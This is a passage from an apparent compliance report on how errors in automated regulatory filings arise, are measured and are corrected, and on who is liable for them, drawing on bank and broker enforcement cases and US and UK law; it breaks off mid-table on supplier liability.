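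Random samples work best when errors are scattered, but one faulty rule produces errors concentrated in one group of filings. For example, a bank might buy a smaller bank whose database stores dates in a different order, and its reporting tool might misread every date from that database. If only 40 of the year's 10,000 filings concern the smaller bank's customers, all 40 will be wrong, yet a random sample of 149 has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. A reviewer who does find one may well treat it as an isolated slip and correct only that filing.

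To draw a stratified sample, the bank divides the filings into groups and takes some from each. If it reads ten filings from each source of customer data, it will find wrong dates in all ten from the smaller bank and won't mistake them for an isolated slip. It is also useful to group filings by branch, type of customer, version of the tool and the rule that triggered the report.

The results need to be weighted before anyone quotes an error rate. Suppose the bank reads the ten filings from the smaller bank and 139 others, and finds that all ten and one of the 139 are wrong. The unweighted error rate is 11 in 149, or 7.4%, but the smaller bank's filings make up only 0.4% of all filings. Weighting each group by its share of all filings gives an estimated error rate of about 1.1%.

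Someone must also think of the right groups beforehand. If nobody at the bank knows about the two date formats, the staff may group filings by branch and amount and miss the fault. The software can help by listing unusual combinations of data sources and rules, so that staff can read at least one filing from each. When they find an error, they should then list every other filing that passed through the same rule.

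### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Sampling measures the errors in filings. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, a firm can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in drafts before review and count how many the reviewers find. Litvak and the researchers who tested the physicians used the same method.

The firm can also use the result to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. Suppose a bank seeds 100 errors over a year, and its analysts catch 60 of them and correct 300 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as the seeded ones, those 300 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 500 real errors and about 200 went out in filings.

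Small tests give imprecise estimates of how many errors reviewers catch. If a bank plants 20 errors and analysts catch 12, the observed catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The estimated number of real errors they missed then ranges from about 70 to more than 500. With 100 planted errors and the same observed catch rate, the range narrows to about 130 to 300.

The estimate also depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble real ones. Wrong totals are easy to plant and relatively easy to catch, so a test made up of them will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The bank should seed the kinds of errors it has found in past drafts and count each type separately. To test for omissions, it can remove the teller's note from the evidence the tool displays for a closed case but leave the note in the branch system, where an analyst who looks beyond the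 tool's summary will find it. The bank should also track how often analysts reject correct drafts, because an analyst who rejects every draft will catch every seeded error.

A draft seeded with errors to test reviewers must never reach the authority. A false suspicious activity report (SAR) about a real person would be hard to correct, so the bank should use invented customers and mark the test cases with a label that is hidden from the analyst but readable by the filing program. The program should block anything with that label, even if it has a valid approval.

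The scores are more useful for comparing screens than for ranking analysts. If analysts catch 40% of omissions with the narrative alone and 65% when they also see a list of the systems searched, the bank has a reason to include the list. Ranking analysts seems unwise with the numbers above, because two equally good analysts who each saw 20 seeded errors could get different scores by chance.

### Whether oversight only moves the blame

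Critics of human oversight argue that its main effect is to provide someone to blame. They say the firm gains the speed of automation, while the reviewer gets a queue nobody could read properly and is the person named in the record when something goes wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, cites a well-known work in this line of criticism, Green's 2022 article on the flaws of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms.

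The physicians' results support the critics, because a check that misses two-thirds of the errors is too unreliable for the role many rules give it. The Delve dispute also supports them, whichever side is right. The company's reply makes customers responsible for templates and auditors responsible for opinions. That division is reasonable if both groups really do the reviewing, but it protects only the supplier if they approve documents without reviewing them.

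The Citigroup case counts against the strongest version of the argument. The trader made the typing error, overrode the warnings and clicked "OK", so the firm had an obvious person to blame. The FCA still fined the firm £27.8 million and criticised the design of the pop-up, the missing limit and the monitoring. A second British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it another £33.88 million for failures that included its risk management and controls (*Final Notice*, 2024).

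Evidence also suggests that the design of a review changes what it catches, although little of it comes from people doing compliance work. Specialists on familiar tasks showed less automation bias than online workers. Lijo's AI reviewer missed wrong figures in 22.5% of briefs, but missed none when it was given the true error rate, which a bank could easily give its analysts. Litvak's combined systems caught 93 errors, while the best single system caught 71.

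*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists remedies that managers can try: asking reviewers for a verdict before they see the tool's, having them explain agreements as well as disagreements, limiting their workload, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. A firm needs its own before-and-after tests to learn how much these remedies help, since analysts can end up pasting the same explanation into every case.

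The critics are therefore right about any sign-off whose catch rate nobody has measured, which is probably most of them. Their argument is weaker against a bank that tests its reviewers, finds that they miss 40% of wrong drafts, and responds with better screens, hard blocks or a slower queue. If the bank changed nothing after that result, it would show that it mainly wanted the signature.

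## How wrong automated filings multiply and are corrected

When an automated filing program makes an error, it repeats it in every report that meets the same condition until somebody compares its output with the source data. A clerk who gets the same share of reports wrong, such as one in 200, makes errors that fall on different customers and fields, and most happen only once.

The number of wrong reports equals the number filed per day, times the share affected, times the number of days before anyone notices the error. Checking more often can reduce only that delay. The error often comes from a mapping, the table that links codes in the firm's records to items in the report. It can also come from a wrongly set threshold or a new version of one program that no longer works with another.

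A repeated automated error is easier to trace than a clerk's errors, which staff have to find one at a time. Once an engineer knows the condition that triggers it, a database query can list every affected report.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a third code

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them at once. Australian banks had 10 business days to report a cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. The bank's program searched for the machines' two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013, and generated a report whenever the cash reached the reporting threshold, and it worked when the bank tested it at launch.

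A month later the bank noticed that its online banking site showed an error message for cash-only deposits. To remove the message, it gave certain cash deposits a third code, 5000, in November 2012. Nobody added that code to the reporting program's search, so the program missed every deposit coded 5000 until September 2015, according to the statement of agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

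The bank missed the deadline for 53,506 reports, covering A$624.7 million. These were about 95% of the reportable deposits at the machines, but only 2.3% of the roughly 2.3 million threshold reports the bank filed over the same period. On average, about 1,600 reports a month were missing from a normal flow of nearly 70,000. The gap began small, because the bank had only 58 machines in November 2012. The bank's monthly total would probably have looked normal, but a separate count for the machines would have shown almost no reports.

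AUSTRAC found the gap through a suspicious matter report, the Australian equivalent of a SAR, that the bank filed on 7 August 2015. The report mentioned two large cash deposits. AUSTRAC looked for the matching threshold reports, could not find them, and contacted the bank four days later. The bank filed those two reports on 24 August and the other 53,504 a month after that.

The delay mattered because investigators cannot trace money once it has moved on. Of the late reports, 1,656 related to money-laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating and prosecuting, or to connected accounts.

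The bank paid A$700 million for all its failures in the case. In *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia accepted the parties' proposal that A$125 million of this was an appropriate single penalty for all the late threshold reports. The maximum for each late report was at least A$11 million, so separate penalties could in theory have totalled more than A$588 billion.

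### Sigma Broking: nearly every report wrong

Sigma Broking, a London firm that trades futures and options for institutions, must tell the FCA who bought and sold in each reportable transaction. The FCA uses these reports to look for market abuse. Sigma set up its reporting system incorrectly when new European rules took effect in 2018. Some reports reversed the buyer and seller, and some left out details of how trades were divided among clients. If a client bought options just before good news, a report with the sides reversed would show the client selling them.

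The faults affected 924,584 transactions between December 2018 and December 2023, nearly all of those Sigma had to report. Because the reports shared the same faults, an employee who compared one with another might have noticed nothing odd.

The FCA's monitoring systems detected the problem, and the regulator contacted Sigma in May 2023. Sigma had hired an outside reviewer two months earlier but did not mention this until June.

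The FCA based the fine on the number of reports, starting with £2 for each, or £1,849,168 in total. It took 30% of that to reflect the seriousness of the breach. It then added 40% for aggravating factors, which included a 2022 fine for similar failings, and doubled the result as a deterrent. After a 30% discount for settling, Sigma paid £1,087,300 in 2025.

### Wells Fargo Advisors: two lists of country codes

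The American case concerns reports that require someone to judge whether activity is suspicious. Wells Fargo Advisors, a brokerage, used software to flag wire transfers involving about 160 countries that its parent company rated as high or moderate risk for money laundering. The parent's list and the wire data used different international standards for country codes. The monitoring system translated between them until January 2019, when the firm installed a new version that did not.

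The codes differed for about 100 of the countries. For 58 of them, the new version could not produce an alert. The other 42 still triggered alerts, but only because their code in the wire data matched the listed code of another risky country by chance. Because alerts still worked for these 42 and for the 60 unaffected countries, the system appeared to be working. A tester who tried five countries at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing all five pass, but testing all 160 would have revealed the failures.

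Wells Fargo Clearing Services' system failed to generate about 1,708 alerts in eight months. FINRA found the problem in September 2019 during a routine examination, when it asked why certain transfers had not triggered alerts. Staff then reviewed all 1,708 transfers, which took until February 2020, and the firm filed at least 25 suspicious activity reports (SARs). The reports were 157 days late on average, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Clearing Services, LLC* (2022). The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

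The firm later discovered that its monitoring system had also not properly taken in wire data in certain situations, including on days when banks were closed but brokerages were open. This separate fault affected only 11 days in about two years but led to at least nine more late SARs, some more than three years late. The firm paid $7 million for both faults.

| Case | How long the fault lasted | Reports affected | Who raised it | Penalty | Penalty per report |
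|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | 34 months | 53,506 late | AUSTRAC | A$125 million of A$700 million | About A$2,340 |
| Sigma | 5 years | 924,584 incomplete or inaccurate | FCA | £1,087,300 | About £1.18 |
| Wells Fargo Advisors | 8 months, and 11 separate days | At least 34 SARs late | FINRA, then the firm itself | $7 million | About $206,000 |

Penalties per report vary so widely that a firm cannot estimate its exposure from the number of bad reports alone. The Wells Fargo figure is high partly because thousands of missed alerts led to only a small number of SARs, and because the SEC had already penalised the firm in 2017 for at least 50 late SARs.

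A regulator was the first to raise the main fault in all three cases. Firms may find their own mistakes more often than this suggests, because a firm that catches an error within a week and corrects it is unlikely to appear in a published penalty notice.

### No known case over an AI-written report

All three firms used conventional software with fixed rules, and no language model wrote any of their reports. The cases are good evidence of how a mistake spreads through a reporting system, but they do not show how often AI tools make one.

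*How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026) reports that federal securities regulators have stepped up enforcement as brokers and advisers adopt AI. Even so, no public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to penalise a firm over an AI-generated report to a regulator. The nearest examples come from the courts. *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania punished two lawyers for submitting at least eight case citations invented by AI. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

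The apparent lack of cases is weak evidence that AI-written reports are sound. Opposing lawyers and judges can look up a false citation, but hardly anyone outside the bank can check a confidential report. A regulator may also penalise a false report without mentioning that AI wrote it. The penalties above came three to seven years after the faults began, so a drafting tool that went wrong in 2024 might not lead to a published penalty until 2027 or later.

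### Four faults and how to find them

A firm finds these errors by reconciliation, which means matching its source records against the reports the authority accepted. The firm has to check in both directions, because starting from the reports will never reveal a transaction that produced no report.

| Fault | What the comparison shows | Repair | What the repair cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not filed | A reportable transaction with no report | File the report late | The time in which investigators could have used it |
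| Filed late | A correct report dated after the deadline | Nothing to correct in the report | The same lost time |
| Filed wrongly | A report that differs from the source record | Amend it, or cancel and resubmit it | Decisions that somebody made using the wrong version |
| Filed when it should not have been | A report without the facts that would justify it | Cancel it if the system allows, otherwise amend it | The position of a person whom the authority never suspected |

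The comparison can't catch errors in the reporting program's mapping if it relies on that mapping. If Commonwealth Bank had checked its reports against a list of deposits coded 5022 and 4013, the two would have agreed for three years. The bank needed to start from the cash its machines had counted, whatever the code. A firm can also have software list every code that appears in its data but not in the mapping. That list would have included Commonwealth Bank's code 5000 on the first day the code was used.

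In September 2017, two years after AUSTRAC's call, the bank began matching every threshold transaction at its machines with a report and reviewing the mismatches weekly. Since Australian banks have 10 business days to file, a weekly check can catch a missing report before it is late. In October, the bank added a second check to make sure the first was working.

### The unjustified secret report

Reconciliation is weakest at finding a suspicion report that the bank should never have filed. The transactions in the report may match the bank's records exactly even though the conclusion is wrong. For example, a bank's software might merge two customers who have the same name and birthday, then report one of them for the other's cash deposits. Comparing the report with the merged record would not reveal the error.

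With most filings, someone outside the firm has a reason to notice errors. A taxpayer can read her own return, and AUSTRAC could see that two reports were missing. But when a bank files a secret report about a customer, she cannot check it, and the authority has no second account of the facts to compare with the bank's. Only the bank can discover an error in such a report, and it has little incentive to look. The fines in the three cases above were for missing, late or inaccurate reports, and none was for reporting an innocent person.

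Even when the bank finds the mistake, it cannot fully undo it. Sigma could cancel a bad transaction report and submit a corrected one. A US bank can amend a mistaken SAR to say that the suspicion had no basis. But investigators may already have read the original SAR or copied its details into another file, and the bank has no way to check. The customer cannot ask for the report to be removed, because nobody will confirm to her that it exists.

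The bank can do more about its own records. Its systems may use the mistaken SAR to calculate the customer's risk score or to flag her account for a closure review. The bank has to keep its copy of the report, but it should mark that copy as mistaken, exclude it from risk scoring and closure reviews, and reverse any restriction that resulted from it. If it corrects only the filing, the customer could still lose her account because of a suspicion the bank no longer holds.

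### Correcting 900 reports

Suppose a large American bank's software files 2,000 currency transaction reports a day. On 1 June the bank installs an update that misreads one field for deposits at drive-through counters. The reports then name the account's owner as the person who brought the cash, even when an employee or bookkeeper did. The error affects 0.5% of reports, or ten a day. A branch manager notices it on the morning of 30 August, after 90 days, when 900 of the 180,000 reports filed since the update are wrong.

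The bank first has to stop filing bad reports. If it stops all filing, 2,000 reports a day will pile up, each due at FinCEN within 15 days of the transaction. A pause of a day or two is safe if the bank normally files promptly, and sensible while nobody knows how far the fault extends. Once the bank has traced the fault to drive-through deposits, it can hold back only those reports. Preparing ten reports a day by hand, at 15 minutes each, takes an analyst two and a half hours.

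Before anyone repairs the program, the bank should save copies of the faulty version, its settings and mapping, the input data, the reports sent and FinCEN's acknowledgements as evidence. It should also suspend any automatic deletion. If the bank normally erases its logs after 60 days, it has already lost those from June. If a language model wrote the reports, the bank also needs the prompts and the exact model version.

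The firm must then find the first bad report. The date of the update is a good clue but not proof, since the fault might have existed earlier for another reason. If the fault was continuous once it began, an engineer can check a day in the middle of the suspect period, then repeat the process in the earlier half if the fault was present or the later half if it was not. Nine checks are enough to search a whole year. Each check must use a drive-through deposit in which the owner did not bring the cash, because even on a bad day, 199 of every 200 reports are correct. The method fails for intermittent faults, so the firm has to check every day for those. At Wells Fargo Advisors, for example, an engineer who checked only ordinary working days would have found nothing wrong.

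The bank identifies the affected reports by running the original deposit records for the whole period through a corrected program and comparing the results with what it filed. This produces the list of 900 and may also reveal reports that the bank should have filed but didn't. For example, a bookkeeper who brought in $6,000 for each of two shops on the same day carried $12,000, which is over the $10,000 threshold, but the faulty program credited the cash to two different owners, so neither reached it. Say the comparison finds 36 such cases, all of which a search of the filed reports alone would have missed.

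First estimates of how many reports are affected are often wrong. Sigma told the FCA in January 2024 that some 984,000 reports might be affected, and it took another year to correct them and reach a final count of 924,584. Reports that depend on judgement also take longer to rebuild. Commonwealth Bank filed more than 53,000 threshold reports within about six weeks of AUSTRAC's call, because the duty to file depended on the amount of cash. Wells Fargo Advisors took about four months to review 1,708 transfers, because a person had to decide whether each was suspicious.

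A language model's errors could be much harder to list. If a drafting tool had invented a detail in 900 of 180,000 narratives, the affected filings might have no field in common that a query could search for. Software could compare the names and amounts with the source records, but someone would have to read the text to find an invented customer remark. At 15 minutes each, rereading all 180,000 would take 45,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 analysts. Reviewing a known list of 900 would take 225 hours.

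The bank should start its corrections with the newest of the 36 missing reports. A report on a 25 August deposit is not due until 9 September, so the bank can still file it on time, but the June reports are already late. Next, it should send the late and corrected reports that concern customers already under investigation. Software can produce the 900 amendments because the tellers' records contain the right names, but an employee should check the first few dozen before the bank sends the rest. The bank must also confirm that FinCEN has accepted each one.

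A bank should notify the authority before it finishes this work and give the full account afterwards. Commonwealth Bank disclosed its fault to AUSTRAC on 8 September 2015, 16 days before it had filed most of the missing reports. The FCA counted Sigma's slow disclosure as an aggravating factor, but it did not criticise the firm for a first estimate that was too high. Another British firm, Infinox, learned from an outside review that it had failed to report 46,053 trades in contracts that track the price of a single share. CMS's *FCA*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that Infinox did not tell the regulator, which then found the gap itself and fined the firm £99,200. A useful first notice gives the cause as far as the bank knows it, the dates, an estimate labelled as such, and a date for the next update.

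Besides checking that new reports are correct, the bank should test the repair by running the 900 old cases through the new version and confirming that the right names appear. It should then run a few days of ordinary deposits through both the old and new versions to make sure the repair has not changed the other 1,990 reports a day.

After repairing a fault, a firm also has to check that the old records are right. Commonwealth Bank's second fault came from a data merge in October 2012 that left a field blank for 778,370 accounts. Rules in its monitoring system depended on that field, so the system did not always produce alerts as intended. The bank found the error itself in June 2014 and had stopped it from creating new blanks by September. It did not finish filling in the existing blanks until October 2015, so some accounts lacked the intended monitoring for more than a year after the repair.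 The court accepted A$100 million as the appropriate share of the penalty for this fault.

The bank with the drive-through counters should keep comparing its reports with the tellers' records after the repair. It should also repeat the tests whenever a connected system changes, since a test at launch did not protect Commonwealth Bank from a later change. If the drive-through bank had made this comparison every week from the start, it could have found the fault after about 70 wrong reports.

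## Who answers for a wrong filing or control change

Suppose a supplier wrote the update that led to the 900 wrong reports on drive-through deposits, an engineer installed it, a manager approved it and a supervisor signed the daily batches. FinCEN will still question the bank about the reports, because the bank was required to file them. Whether the bank can recover money from the supplier or discipline the manager depends on contracts and employment law.

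### Boyle's lawyer and the missed deadline

An American tax case gives the clearest reasons for leaving the duty with the person who first had it. Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's will, hired a lawyer to handle the estate, whose tax return was due by 14 June 1979. Boyle handed over all the records and called several times to check on progress. But the lawyer's office had left the deadline off its calendar, and the return went in three months late. The IRS charged a penalty of $17,124.45.

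The statute excuses a late return if the delay is due to "reasonable cause" and not to "willful neglect". Two lower courts thought that relying on a lawyer was reasonable cause, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *United States v. Boyle* (1985). The Court accepted that Boyle, the executor, was prudent to hire a lawyer and may reasonably have expected him to meet the deadline. That might resolve the matter between Boyle and his lawyer, but Congress had put the duty to file on the executor, not on his agent. The Court added that checking a deadline takes "no special training or effort".

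The Court treated advice on the law differently. If an accountant wrongly tells a client that no return is due, the client can usually rely on the advice, because most people cannot spot an expert's mistake and requiring a second opinion would defeat the purpose of hiring an expert.

Courts have applied the deadline rule to taxpayers who blamed their staff or software. According to Deloitte, the owner of All Stacked Up Masonry was injured and left the payroll taxes to an employee who could not work the tax software. The company sued to recover $95,590.67 in penalties and interest. RSM's *Employment tax obligations are non-delegable as a matter of law* (2020) reports that the court ruled against the company in 2020, holding that such delegation cannot be reasonable cause as a matter of law. Tax Notes discusses another case, in which the IRS rejected a return that a taxpayer had sent through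 Intuit's software. He had not checked the email account he gave Intuit or the filing status in the program, and the court refused to excuse him.

### Should e-filing change the rule?

Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, had a better excuse than Boyle. He reviewed the returns his accountant had prepared for tax years 2014 to 2016, then signed Form 8879 to authorise the accountant to file them. The accountant filed none of them. According to Lee, the firm's software could not handle returns that complex, and nobody told him. The IRS had an old address for him, so he found out only when an agent came to his office in December 2018.

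Lee owed more than $70,000 in penalties. He also lost a $288,409 credit for overpaid 2014 tax. Because the return was filed in December 2018, he could claim back only payments made since June 2015, and he had made his last payment in April 2015.

Before his appeal, it was unsettled whether Boyle's rule covered electronic returns. Tax Controversy 360's *Reasonable Cause for E-Filing Errors?* (2019) reported that a federal appeals court had declined to decide the point that year, and Tax Notes' *Padda v Comm'r* (2020) said the rule "seems incongruent with e-filing". A taxpayer who signs a paper return can mail it personally, but one who signs Form 8879 has to wait for a preparer to submit the return.

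Lee built three arguments on that difference. The Eleventh Circuit rejected them all in an opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023):

- **Nothing was left for him to do.** Boyle's lawyer had not finished the return, whereas Lee had checked and signed his. The court replied that Form 8879 only authorises filing. A return counts as filed when the IRS acknowledges it, and Lee never asked the accountant or the IRS whether that had happened.
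- **The duty had moved to the accountant.** Preparers who expect to file more than ten individual returns a year generally have to file electronically, and IRS guidance gives them three days to send a completed return. The court answered that guidance cannot override the Supreme Court. Lee could also have filed the return himself, or taken the accountant's version and posted it.
- **The failure was beyond his control.** The court reserved that excuse for things like illness and postal delays. About 90% of individual returns now go in electronically, so if the complexity of e-filing were an excuse, nearly every late filer would have it.

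The second answer is the weakest in practice, since few people who hire an accountant want to file their own returns. The first is much stronger, because a taxpayer can confirm receipt by phone or on the IRS website without knowing tax law. Federal Tax Procedure's *Failure to File Penalty When Return Not Filed* (2023) calls the result "logical and probably necessary" after Boyle. According to The Tax Adviser, one trial court held in 2019 that even without Boyle, it would "never be reasonable to blindly take someone's word" on filing.

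Judge Lagoa agreed with the outcome in Lee's case but wrote separately about the danger to taxpayers. She was not sure the law would excuse Lee even if his accountant had lied to him about filing. In December 2024, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, proposed that Congress widen relief from the penalty.

Lee sued the accountant, who settled. An outside agent may therefore end up paying the client for the failure, but the client still owes the IRS.

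### A screening service that ran monthly

Boyle and Lee interpreted an excuse in one tax statute, so they do not bind a bank's other regulators. But the same approach appears in sanctions law, where it covers a control that failed to act. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people whose property American firms must block. On 21 September 2020, it added two customers of MidFirst Bank in Oklahoma, but the bank did not block their accounts until 14 days later.

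OFAC (2022) traced the delay to a misunderstanding. MidFirst thought its supplier checked all its customers against the list every day, but the supplier checked only new customers and changed accounts daily, and everyone else once a month. The bank also ran its own monthly check on existing customers, but the next one fell on the same day as the supplier's.

MidFirst processed 34 payments in the meantime. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation but did not fine the bank. OFAC held it against MidFirst that the bank had "reason to know" how often the supplier checked, since the contract set this out. OFAC did not need to show that anyone knew the accounts were still open, because civil liability for breaking US sanctions does not require fault.

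More frequent screening would have prevented less than the release might suggest. Five payments worth $604,000 went through between 2 p.m. and 5:48 p.m. on the first day, and the other 29 came to $9,879.02. A nightly check would have missed about 98% of the money. OFAC gave the bank credit for that, but all 34 payments were violations. John Smith, a lawyer quoted by Mondaq, thought OFAC wanted every bank to call its supplier and ask what the service covers.

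### Three standards of fault

Whether anyone besides the firm must answer depends largely on what an authority has to prove about that person.

| Standard | What matters | Example | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | The prohibited or missing act | A payment for somebody on the sanctions list | The firm |
| Negligence | Whether the person took reasonable care | A manager never tests what the supplier promised | The firm, and in Britain a senior manager |
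| Knowing falsehood | Whether the person knew the statement was false | A finance chief signs accounts that include invented sales | The signer, and often the firm |

One statute can use several standards. A taxpayer who files a return late has to prove that carelessness was not the cause, and after Boyle cannot do so just by showing that they relied on an agent. If $100,000 of tax is due and the return is three months late, the penalty is 15%, or $15,000. It rises to $45,000 if the failure to file was fraudulent.

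The BSA's civil penalty for negligence is small and applies to the institution. Its larger penalties for wilful violations also apply to directors, officers and employees. FinCEN treats recklessness as wilful in civil cases, so an officer who ignores an obvious risk can be liable without intending a violation.

### When nobody knew

A charge of knowingly signing a false certification requires a person who knew it was false. In the drive-through case, the bank made 900 false statements to the government, but the tellers had entered the right names, the engineer did not know what the field meant, and the supervisor saw only the daily totals.

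American courts have partly closed this gap by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge in criminal cases. The rule applies to someone who believes a fact is highly probable and takes steps to avoid confirming it. A finance chief who tells staff not to send her the tool's test results because she expects them to be bad is not protected by her failure to read them. The rule does not cover someone who never suspected a problem.

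A court can also treat a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In the early 1980s, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 by giving a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no currency reports. In 1987 an appeals court upheld its conviction and approved an instruction telling the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. The jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

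On that reasoning, the drive-through bank knew who had brought the cash, because its tellers did. It would still have a good defence that it did not act wilfully if it had tested the update and corrected the reports promptly. Nobody can yet say whether a bank counts as knowing a fact that only a program has processed. Other courts have been reluctant to combine the knowledge of innocent employees when the offence requires an intent to deceive.

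### What Sarbanes-Oxley officers certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders claimed not to have known what was in the books. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood. They also state that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls and have evaluated whether those controls work.

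Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer acted wilfully.

Suppose a company uses a language model to read sales contracts and record the revenue. After the supplier updates the model, it starts to miss cancellation clauses, and the company overstates its quarterly revenue by $12 million. If the chief financial officer did not know, she has committed no crime under section 906, and her statement that the report is correct to the best of her knowledge is true.

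Her statement about the controls is easier to test, because she knows whether anyone showed her an evaluation that covered the contract tool. If nobody did and she signed anyway, investigators can point to her knowledge of that omission, even though the error was hidden from her. The gap remains if her staff left the tool out of the evaluation and assured her it was complete.

Executives may have to repay part of their bonuses after a wrong filing, even if nobody misbehaved. Stock-exchange rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies that restate their figures to recover any bonus money executives received beyond what the correct figures would have earned them.

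Some environmental reports use the same method. In the standard certification for water-discharge permits, the signer states that the company's system was designed so that "qualified personnel" would properly gather and evaluate the information. If software now does both and no qualified person checks it, a plant manager who signs the certification may be making a false statement about the process, even when every measurement is correct.

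### The compliance officer and the alert cap

Control settings more often leave evidence that a particular person knew about the problem. In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce, largely because it had too few people to investigate more. FinCEN found that subordinates had warned LaFontaine about the cap and that he had not done enough to fix it.

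His case would look much the same if an AI tool had proposed the cap. A harder case is an officer who approves a tool to "optimise" alerts and never learns that it has reached the same setting through a series of small changes. No subordinate has warned her, because none chose the cap. FinCEN would then have to argue that letting software change a monitoring system without watching the results was reckless in itself. That argument is reasonable if nobody checked the results for a year, but weak if the tool had run for only a month with good checks in place.

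### Britain's senior managers

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, people in the most important jobs at a financial firm need the regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove that failure, but it does not have to prove that the manager knew about the breach.

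A regulator has already fined one manager over reliance on a supplier. TSB, a British bank, moved its accounts to a new computer platform in 2018, and many customers could not use them for days or weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready to run the platform.

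The regulators have declined to create a special senior manager role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says attention is likely to fall on whoever holds the chief operations function. That could leave it unclear who answers for a reporting tool, because the operations chief runs the technology while the money laundering reporting officer, also a senior manager, answers for suspicion reports. If the tool wrongly closes alerts, each can say the other was in charge of it. A firm can prevent this by naming the tool in one of the two managers' statements of responsibilities.

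In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on accountability (Ropes & Gray). Lawyers made a similar request that month because they were concerned that gaps in the rules could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failures (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*). The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance followed in July and left the regime unchanged, although Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026) said clarification was expected for autonomous AI.

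The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. Several of them concern who answers for a tool:

- Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas. They do not have to be technical experts but must understand enough to challenge what they are told, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).
- Firms remain accountable for AI they outsource, and some had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.
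- Some firms set up governance only after deploying a tool, which left gaps in accountability.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's examples create no new requirements and prescribe no single model of governance. A manager can therefore learn from them that untested assurances are not enough, but not how much testing would be enough. The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents that will cover delegated authority and accountability, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

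That leaves some time before the hardest cases arise. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published a week later, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The sample does not represent the whole sector.

### The safe harbour for suspicion reports

Under the BSA, an American bank that reports a possible crime in a SAR is not liable to the customer or anyone else for making the report, even if the SAR turns out to be wrong. This safe harbour also covers the bank's directors, officers, employees and agents. It does not stop the government from penalising the bank for bad reporting.

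It is unsettled whether the statute's protection covers a report that no person reviewed. In 2019, the OCC accepted one bank's plan for such reports but left this question to FinCEN. The statute's wording favours the bank, since the protection applies to an institution's disclosure regardless of how the institution prepared it. A supplier that files for the bank may also count as its agent.

Courts disagree, however, about whether a bank must have acted in good faith. Federal appeals courts in New York in 1999 and Boston in 2003 held that good faith is not required. The appeals court in Atlanta, which later decided Lee's case, held in 1997 that a bank needs a good-faith suspicion of a possible crime. Under that view, if software raised the alert, wrote the report and sent it, a customer could ask whether anyone suspected her.

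The bank's best argument is that its compliance staff decided in advance which patterns were suspicious, and the software found one. This argument is strong for a scenario that looks for cancelled cash entries, but weak for one that only counts deposits just under $10,000. A bank that wants the protection should have a named person write down why each scenario justifies suspicion before software files reports based on it. No published ruling appears to have tested any of this.

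### What a supplier will pay

An accountant who forgets to file can face a claim for professional negligence. A software supplier usually keeps the equivalent claim small through its contract. A disclaimer typically requires the customer to review all output before using it. A cap limits the supplier's total liability, often to a year's fees, and another clause excludes indirect losses. The supplier may also give an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, but it commonly applies to claims by outsiders, such as a patent holder, and not to a regulator's demands.

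Suppose the drive-through bank pays its supplier $200,000 a year. The faulty update costs it $300,000 in corrections, $150,000 in compensation to customers and a $1 million penalty. The contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees and excludes penalties and indirect losses.

| | Standard contract | Negotiated contract, with a cap of five years' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections the bank can claim | $300,000 | $300,000 |
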